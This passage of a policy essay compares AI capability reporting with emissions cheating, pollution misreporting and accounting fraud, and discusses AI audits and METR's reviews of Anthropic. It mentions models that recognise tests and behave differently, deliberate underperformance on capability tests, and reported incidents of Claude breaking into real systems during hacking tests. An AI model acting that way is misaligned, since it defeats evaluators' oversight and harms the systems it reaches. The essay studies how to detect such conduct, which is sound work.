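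Volkswagen's falsehood has been proven, but not by the road measurements alone. The legal limit applied to the laboratory test, and the ICCT had found that other companies' diesels also exceeded limits on the road. When *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reviewed the case for Congress, only Volkswagen had been accused of using a defeat device in those cars. Regulators learned where to look from the measurements, but they needed the software and the company's admissions to establish why the emissions were high.

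### Why official tests missed it

According to ICCT (2015), American officials tested about 15 per cent of vehicles to confirm the manufacturers' results. Manufacturers also had to test cars that customers had driven for some time, and the EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci reports that neither of these later checks found a problem with the Volkswagens.

The checks used standard laboratory procedures, so the software could recognise them too. Repeating such a test does not help if it has no chance of exposing a defeat device. Cars did not have to be tested on the road, although heavy trucks already did.

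Regulators already knew about defeat devices when they failed to catch Volkswagen's diesel cheating. The EPA had accused Volkswagen of using one in 1973, and it accused seven makers of heavy-duty engines of the same thing in 1998. Reliance on manufacturers' own tests was at most part of the problem, because Europe relied more on government tests before sale and also missed the cheating. An honest inspector who followed the published test schedule would have recorded the same low emissions as the manufacturer.

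Within days of Volkswagen's admission, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might add tests to look for defeat devices. Volkswagen's later settlement required the company to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

### Blue-sky days in China

Volkswagen had to fool an instrument, but officials in Chinese cities could change the reported figures more directly, because they collected their own pollution data and sent it to the central government. The government ranked cities partly by their number of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed at or below 100, and officials' promotion depended partly on their environmental record.

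Between 2006 and 2010, a city in which a share p of the days were blue-sky days received this many points for air quality, up to a maximum of 20:

20 × (p − 0.30) ÷ 0.55.

A city earned the maximum score once 85 per cent of its days were blue-sky days. Below that, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, but a day with a reading of 101 earned no more than a day with a reading of 300. Officials therefore had the most to gain from slightly lowering readings just above the cut-off.

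Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of such changes. They obtained confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010 and measured how common readings were immediately below the cut-off (f−) and immediately above it (f+). Their test statistic estimates

θ = ln f+ − ln f−.

If a city reports 100 days in a narrow band below the line and 60 in an equally narrow band above it, θ is about −0.5. If the city reports honestly, θ should be near zero, because nobody can control air pollution precisely enough to keep it just below the line.

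About half of the cities had a suspicious break at the cut-off in their figures for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), the pollutant that caused most of the days above it. In the main estimate of the 2013 working version, Ghanem and Zhang flagged 61 cities, compared with about six expected by chance. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) had already found a break at the same cut-off in 37 large cities, using the published index.

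Some cities briefly closed factories or restricted driving to reach their targets. These steps clean the air, so they are a form of threshold avoidance and don't make the reports false. They can increase the number of days below the line, but they shouldn't cause a sudden break exactly at the line. Ghanem and Zhang describe their evidence as suggestive because it depends on that assumption. Their test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading.

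### What automatic reporting revealed

From around 2013, China connected its air-quality monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the change to estimate how much cities had underreported pollution. It compared PM10 readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after automation.

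According to the 2020 working version of the paper by Greenstone and colleagues, reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre when monitoring was automated, which is 35 per cent of the average after automation. Satellite images showed no matching change in the air, and the stations used the same PM10 equipment as before. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched on the government's deadline, so it is unlikely to be the result of cities choosing a convenient date.

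These figures suggest underreporting went far beyond the cut-off. If a city took 10 micrograms off one reading in ten, its average would fall by only 1 microgram. Before automation, a daily PM10 figure needed only 12 hours of data, so cities could have distorted many more days by leaving out their most polluted hours. The new minimum was 20 hours, but Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter standard couldn't by itself explain the jump.

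After automation, pollution readings showed a statistically significant rise in 33 of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger rises. The readings also stopped clustering at the official thresholds.

Automation may not have ended misreporting permanently. China later assigned outside firms to run the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) reports that pollution readings fell around the time a city signed related contracts with the firm that ran its monitors. An instrument's independence can therefore depend on who pays its operator. Researchers tested the effect of who pays directly with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

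### Cleaner air on monitoring days

In the United States, many stations measured particle pollution only one day in six, and the EPA published the dates a year ahead. Measuring every day cost about twice as much per station. Areas that exceeded the limits faced stricter rules for factories and could lose federal money for roads, so local governments had reason to want clean air on the scheduled days.

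Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to study the air around 1,193 monitoring stations that did not measure every day. The air was on average 1.6 per cent dirtier on days when the monitors were off. The difference exceeded 7 per cent when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit. It disappeared after a station closed, and there was no such difference around stations that measured every day.

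Suppose a county's monitor averages 14.5 micrograms on scheduled days, just under the annual limit of 15 that applied during most of this period. If the air is 7 per cent dirtier on the other five days of each six-day cycle, the true average is about 15.3, and the county should have failed.

Local governments may also have contributed. Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a day when monitors were running. The difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't be the main cause. Zou suspects that some factories also cut production on the scheduled days, but satellites can't show who agreed to do so.

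The monitors in this case could have recorded the air accurately, but on unrepresentative days, much as a developer can report a true score from an unrepresentative test. Other cases involve suspected shutdowns of the monitors themselves. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

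### What made the figures unreliable

| Case | What the reporter could predict or control | What depended on the figures | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The test schedule | Permission to sell cars | Deliberate deception, which the company admitted |
| Chinese cities before automation | The data | Rankings and promotion | Widespread underreporting, without proof against particular officials |
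| American counties | The monitoring dates | Costly restrictions | Cleaner air on monitored days, even where the readings were accurate |

In each case, the organisation that supplied or helped to shape the figures also benefited from good ones. Being able to predict when or how measurements would be taken mattered most where the instrument was hard to tamper with. Volkswagen needed to know the test schedule and American counties needed to know the monitoring dates, but a Chinese official who could leave out hours with bad readings did not need to predict anything.

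The sharp cut-off affected who had reason to distort their figures and by how much. It made a small change valuable to a city at 101 or a county close to its limit. Volkswagen's cars were so far above their limit that the company needed a much larger deception. A search for figures just below a threshold would have missed this deception, because the cars passed the laboratory test comfortably.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

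Thompson and colleagues didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because they rented the Jetta and got the Passat from a private owner. Outsiders do need a developer's permission to test a model that it uses only internally. Customers can test a released model, but if it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change it between tests and could in principle give a known evaluator a different version. A model that anyone can download is the closest equivalent to a rented car, because testers can keep an exact copy.

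Discrepancies between a developer's results and an outside tester's are also harder to interpret in AI. A tester's effort can't make a clean car emit 35 times the permitted NOx, but better elicitation can raise a model's score a great deal. An outside score well above the developer's is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than the 2014 road measurements were, though it is still a reason to ask questions.

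A false claim that an AI model can't do a task is in one respect easier to disprove than a false claim about a car's emissions, because one genuine success refutes it. One drive with high emissions proves much less. The BMW exceeded its limit tenfold on the mountain road, and Volkswagen's employees could plausibly blame technical faults for months. However, a successful AI test still wouldn't show whether the developer knew about the capability.

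The case for unpredictable tests also applies well to AI. An authority with access to a model could keep some tasks secret, vary the tools and choose the token limit itself. This would make it harder for a developer to train a model to fail a particular test. It would also help if a model had learned to recognise familiar tests without anyone intending it, a possibility car inspectors never had to consider. Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare, so an authority would probably need some fixed tests as well.

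Zou's findings suggest that the timing of inspections matters too. A developer that knows when inspectors will examine its internal use of AI could restrict its agents that week and relax the rules afterwards. Checks at random times would show its normal practice more accurately. They may not need to be constant, since Zou found no clear gap on average between monitored and unmonitored days around stations that measured every third day. But frequent checks would be harder to run at an AI company than at an air monitor, which follows a simple routine, because each inspection would need scarce experts.

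Automatic reporting should work better for training compute than for capability. Sending a developer's computing logs directly to an authority would remove one opportunity to alter them, though the authority would still have to check that the logs covered all the machines. Sending capability scores automatically would not correct for a weak test.

Volkswagen's admission also depended on the regulators' power to block sales, which most AI authorities lack. The company kept offering excuses until regulators withheld the certificates it needed to sell the following year's cars. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to obtain a comparable certificate before releasing a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, but it has to build a case first, whereas the American car regulators could withhold certificates until Volkswagen gave them an answer.

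## What accounting fraud shows

A company's managers write its accounts and make some of the estimates that determine its profit, and their bonuses and share options are often worth more if that profit is higher. A developer's staff are in a similar position when they design a capability test, run it and report the score.

### How managers change a profit

Suppose customers owe a company $100 million at the end of the year. Some will never pay, so the accounts must include an estimate of how much will go unpaid. If the managers estimate 4 per cent, the company makes a loss of $1 million for the year, and if they estimate 2 per cent, it makes a profit of $1 million. The published profit is the same whatever their reason for choosing 2 per cent. If they honestly expect 2 per cent, they have reported correctly. If they picked the lower number to earn a bonus, they have managed the company's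 earnings, and if their own records point clearly to 4 per cent, the accounts may be fraudulent.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for signs of this in many companies' accounts. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits, and estimated that 30 to 44 per cent of companies heading for a small loss managed to report a profit instead.

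The gap doesn't show how the companies avoided reporting losses. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) defend the original interpretation, which includes both accounting choices and real actions, such as cutting spending before the year ends. Other researchers compared the discretionary estimates of companies that had small profits with those of companies that had small losses, and found too little difference to explain the gap. The gap is therefore good evidence that managers care about avoiding a loss, but poor evidence of fraud at any particular company.

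### Enron's partnerships and Wirecard's missing cash

The energy company Enron made itself look healthier by moving debts and losses into partnerships that its accounts left out. Under the American rules of the time, a company could leave out such an entity if an independent investor controlled it and put up at least 3 per cent of its capital. In one of Enron's partnerships, part of that 3 per cent came from loans that Enron's side had secured. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have included some of the partnerships. The correction added about $600 million to its reported debt for the previous year, and the company went bankrupt a month later. Because the rules allowed companies to leave out partnerships that met the 3 per cent test, readers of the accounts couldn't tell whether an omission was lawful.

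Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that trustees held €1.9 billion for it in Asian bank accounts. An auditor normally checks such a claim by writing directly to the bank. The *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, went three years without getting direct confirmation from a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In June 2020, two Philippine banks said that documents showing they held the money were false. Wirecard then conceded that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency.

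### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how large American frauds came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and narrowed them to 216 by removing small companies, dismissed suits and settlements below $3 million, and by applying other filters. The companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, so these are alleged frauds. For each case, the researchers searched the news coverage, typically about 800 articles, to find who first prompted the revelation. In Enron's case they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

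Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 per cent, and financial analysts about 14 per cent. Journalists and industry regulators, such as agencies that oversee medicines or energy, each exposed 13 per cent. Auditors exposed only 10 per cent, and the SEC 7 per cent.

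Employees often learn about a fraud by doing their jobs, but they need a reason to report it. In American healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of those who had a fraudulent client and didn't expose the fraud.

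### How much fraud stays hidden

These shares cover only the frauds that somebody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how many went unexposed. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron fell, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems before taking responsibility for the accounts. Journalists and short sellers also examined these companies more closely.

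The estimate begins with a simple relationship:

share of companies caught = share committing fraud × chance that a fraud is caught.

Outsiders can observe only the left-hand side. To get further, Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The share caught among Andersen's former clients is then the true rate of fraud, so

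normal chance of detection = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients.

They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies and counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The table shows their results for four measures of misconduct. The counts follow from the totals and ratios they published.

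| Measure | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections of past accounts, apart from clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| SEC accounting cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |
| Shareholder fraud suits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |

New auditors are most likely to find the first two kinds of misconduct, so Dyck and colleagues use those for their best estimate of the chance of detection. That estimate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which implies that roughly two frauds in three stayed hidden. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 suggests that about 10 per cent were committing fraud,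 detected or not.

If some of Andersen's former clients also kept their frauds hidden, the true chance of detection was even lower than estimated. But if those clients were already more dishonest than other companies, the method overestimates hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues tested for this with eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse before 2001. The two groups also had similar rates of detected misconduct from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny faded.

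A more serious weakness is that the first row of the table contains only 21 frauds. Excluding communications and transport companies doubles that row's estimated chance of detection to 0.59, which implies that four of the seven Andersen cases came from that one sector. The second row's estimate barely changes, but a new auditor may also correct an honest judgement that it disagrees with. The 10 per cent figure also combines a detection rate from the first two rows with the number of shareholder suits. Using the suits' own detection rate, 0.47, would lower the figure to 7 per cent.

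Other methods give higher estimates. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) uses past enforcement cases to predict which companies were misreporting, and its basic model implies that 22.3 per cent of listed firms were. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) models a chief executive who can raise the share price by misstating profits. Dyck and colleagues report that this model implies that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6 per cent of manipulation is detected, though it covers milder breaches of accounting rules as well as fraud.

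The estimates differ widely, but they all suggest that most misreporting stayed hidden even though independent auditors examined these companies every year. So the absence of a proven false capability report is weak evidence that AI developers report honestly. An authority could follow the logic of the Andersen study by inspecting some randomly chosen developers much more closely, but it would have far fewer companies to compare. If one report in ten were false and the authority inspected ten, it would have about a one in three chance of finding no false reports (0.9^10).

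### Who pays when a fraud comes to light

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misreporting. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. If one fraud in three is detected, a penalty of that size deters only frauds worth less than about $8 million to the company.

The companies lost far more when customers and investors stopped trusting them, but shareholders bore most of that loss. A chief executive who sold shares while the price was too high might still gain overall. In Zakolyukina's model, the chief executive's expected cost of misleading investors is also low. The honesty condition can therefore hold for a company but not for the person who writes its report.

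### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased the penalties executives can face for false financial reports. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must now personally certify each annual and quarterly report. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false one can face up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged with this crime. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

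Section 404 of the Act, which exempts many companies below the $75 million line, concerns internal controls. These are routine safeguards against error and theft, such as requiring two signatures for a large payment or limiting who can change the books. At larger companies, managers assess these controls and the auditor must examine them too. According to *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (Coates, 2025), a company may keep weak controls as long as it tells investors about them.

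The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors, who had previously overseen themselves. Coates, a Harvard law professor and former SEC official, told Congress that the board had inspected more than 230 audit firms in the previous year and reviewed over 900 audits.

### Whether the Act worked

Companies corrected past accounts more often after the Act, and then less often. Coates attributes the rise to better audits and the later fall to better accounts. That is plausible, but corrections could also have fallen because auditors found fewer of the errors. The evidence from the gap at zero profit is similarly uncertain. Degiannakis et al. cite a 2015 study in which the gap disappeared after the Act, but note that the study used only one measure of earnings.

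Dyck and colleagues found in their earlier study that auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. They link this to a new auditing standard from October 2002, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have contributed little to the rise. They found no effect from the Act's protections for employees who report fraud. In a 2005 survey that Coates cites, 83 per cent of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the Act had increased investors' confidence, but only 33 per cent agreed that it had reduced fraud.

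Good controls also don't guarantee accurate accounts, as Cunningham (2025) argued before the same committee. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about controls at 34 per cent of these companies. They had given favourable opinions to the other 66 per cent, and revised them only after the problem became public.

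Comparing companies inside and outside the auditor requirement is also inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2016, 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies made a serious correction each year, compared with 2.7 per cent of the mid-sized companies that the requirement covered. The rate was 4 per cent for newly listed companies, which were also exempt, but young companies may make more mistakes anyway.

The costs are clearer. In GAO's sample, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption. Smaller companies paid less in total but more relative to their size. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) add that financial regulation has indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size, so an exemption for small companies might not remove them.

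Dyck and colleagues put the total cost of complying with the Act at about $20 billion a year. They also estimate that fraud costs shareholders $254 billion a year, so the Act would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 per cent, though they don't claim that it did. Nearly all large companies came under the Act at about the same time, just after a wave of scandals, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers and found survey evidence of better financial reporting, with costs that fell over time. According to The D&O Diary's summary of the review, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), many of the harms that critics predicted never appeared, but it is also hard to show that the Act did more good than harm.

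In May 2026 the US SEC proposed to loosen these rules by exempting about 1,596 companies, roughly 60 per cent of those now covered, from the auditor's examination of controls, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that this would make an exemption for small and new companies the normal treatment for about 81 per cent of domestic companies.

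### What capability reports lack

Accounts are easier to check than capability reports partly because accountants record every transaction twice. A company that invents a $10 million sale must also record $10 million in cash or in debt owed by the customer. No customer will pay the invented debt, and the company must claim that a particular bank holds the invented cash. If the company keeps inventing sales, the missing amount grows, and an honest letter from a bank can expose it. A developer that reports a hacking score of 10 per cent instead of 88 does not have to invent a matching entry. Training compute is more like a sale, because other firms may hold the bills for the chips and electricity.

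Accountants also share rules about what counts as a sale or a debt. A similar standard for capability tests would make results easier to compare, but it could give developers a precise threshold to work around, as the 3 per cent test did for Enron.

Internal controls may be the easiest part of Sarbanes-Oxley to copy, because developers and officials wouldn't have to agree on how to measure capability. An outside examiner could check whether a developer logs every test it runs, who can delete a result, and whether the report includes the highest score on file. A named executive could certify that the record is complete, which California's SB 53 does not require. These checks would make it harder to hide a high score, but they wouldn't reveal that a test was too weak.

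### Models kept off the books

A model that a company uses only internally is the closest AI equivalent of an off-the-books partnership, because it can create risks for the company and the public without appearing in any product report. The quarterly summaries in California and New York cover some of these models. Leaving teacher models and discarded runs out of a developer's compute total is a related omission.

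A developer could also have another company hold a model, as Enron did with its debts. Suppose it pays an independent firm to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and receives a copy for its own research. California adds up the revenue of companies under common control, but it treats whoever trained the model as the frontier developer. If the independent firm earns less than $500 million a year, it escapes the heaviest duties, and the company that paid for the model could argue that it did not train it. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

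American accounting rules had the same weakness until 2003, when standard-setters stopped relying so heavily on the outside investor's stake. A company now generally has to include an entity in its accounts if it controls the entity's main activities and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. A similar rule for AI would assign a model to the company that directs its training and benefits from its use, even if another firm owns the computers.

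## Who audits, who pays and what auditors may see

An outside auditor can look for hidden test scores and missing models, but it may hesitate to report them if the company it audits hires and pays it. In the accounting cases, half of the auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client. Researchers ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor.

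### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the ordinary system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the plant chose and paid the firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board.

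The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Judging by prices, many auditors seem to have skipped the measurements anyway. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to act on.

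The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
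- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeating one measurement in five makes it risky for an auditor to lie often. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents the results for one plant has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a check, but an auditor who does so for ten plants has only an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10).

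Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants in the ordinary system and found that 29 per cent of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, often just below it. The rate was 23 percentage points lower under the reform, a fall of about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more accurately in the reformed one, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

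About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant in the reformed group received all four changes, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give a clear result. Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it helped by itself, but the evidence came from a comparison that wasn't randomised.

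They also argue that the changes depended on each other. A plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If plants chose their own auditors, one with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers, whatever the repeat measurements found. Neither change would help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. An authority that copied only the cheapest part of the reform couldn't expect the same results.

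The reform had limits. About three plants in ten failed to submit an audit in either year, and auditors still arranged their visits in advance, which let plants clean up for the day. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the reform.

### Choosing an AI auditor

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits in which outside experts use a developer's confidential information to check its safety and security claims. They write that developers now usually grant such access through private contracts and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. As in the ordinary system in Gujarat, a developer can pick the third-party evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this, along with disclosure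 of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can test a leading model thoroughly. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms at work in its first year. If an authority had five qualified AI evaluators and ruled out three because of recent contracts with the developer, it would have only two to choose between, though the developer still couldn't pick the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialists could work together or as subcontractors, since one organisation may understand hacking and another biology.

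A strict waiting period would shrink this small field further. The Carnegie report on California's law, described earlier, lists its contributors' later jobs. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and a member of its advisory group works at OpenAI, according to Ziosi. These moves show how often the same people are in demand as regulators, outside experts and employees, but they don't mean that the contributors' advice was biased.

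### Paying the auditor

The most obvious conflict of interest is a fee that depends on a favourable result. Dave and colleagues cite minimum conditions that third-party evaluators proposed in 2025, which cover such fees, access to models and when an evaluator should step aside. A fixed fee removes this conflict, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn 2 million dollars a year from a developer for the next five years. If a harsh report has a 40 per cent chance of ending the relationship, publishing it costs the evaluator 4 million dollars on average, twice the fee for the audit.

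A central pool, as in Gujarat, would break that link and could reduce the burden on small firms. Suppose three developers have annual revenues of 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million dollars, and a thorough audit of any of them costs 5 million. If each pays for its own audit, the smallest spends 5 per cent of its revenue. If they all pay the same share of revenue into a pool, the smallest pays about 135,000 dollars and the largest about 13.5 million. The largest would object that it was subsidising its rivals, but it probably also has the most models to examine.

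Anthropic's current plans for independent evaluation rely on its own money. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years to build up independent evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding such work. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened customers away from AI could hurt its main business.

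A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate or own shares in it. That is a sensible test, but an evaluator that hired much of its staff with one developer's support would find it hard to pass.

### What an auditor needs to see

Different kinds of access answer different questions about a capability report:

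| Access | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| The released model | What customers can get the model to do |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| The weights (the model's parameters), or permission to train the model further | Whether a little extra training brings out an ability that the tests missed |
| Training logs and earlier versions | How much compute the developer used, and whether it trained the model to do badly on a particular test |
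| Internal results and messages | Whether the developer left its highest score out of the report |
| Staff | Who decided to stop or skip a test, and why |

To find out whether a developer knew that its score was too low, an auditor needs the internal records and the staff.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the first reason is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face breach, because an inspector who saw only release-ready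 models would have missed the prototype behind most of the attack.

Preparing for an outside examination can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

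Random checks, which worked well in Gujarat, suit routine measurements but would be weak at finding rare events. If ten of the 141,000 transcripts contained signs of a break-in, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have only a 7 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten. To find rare events, an auditor has to search everything, usually with software, and needs to know that the company has handed over every file.

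Developers worry that access on this scale will leak their secrets. The worst case would be the theft of a model's weights, because the developer could never get the copy back. But an auditor can work on the company's machines without taking a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise documents that the auditors may not read. Auditors would have to trust what the AI wrote, so the summaries would suit background material better than disputed evidence. An evaluator that works for two rivals, as METR now does for Anthropic and OpenAI, also has to keep each company's secrets from the other.

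### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews show how the amount of access affects what an evaluator can conclude. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, relying partly on its own tests of the model. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence.

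METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. That may well have been a clerical error, but few people outside the company could have found it. METR had seen non-public material, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions for an earlier review.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered a different part of Anthropic's August risk report. It examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"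 and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the figures against the company's logs or test its monitoring themselves. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

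Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. The criticism in the published text is some evidence that the veto didn't silence METR in this case. But readers never see the reviews that developers block, so they can't tell from published reviews how often a veto matters. Redactions can also keep evidence from readers, as they did in METR's November assessment.

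### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic began with METR in October, giving six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

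OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised, because each sees only what OpenAI has agreed to show it for a particular question. METR, for example, will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but it has no access to other runs in this first phase.

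| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
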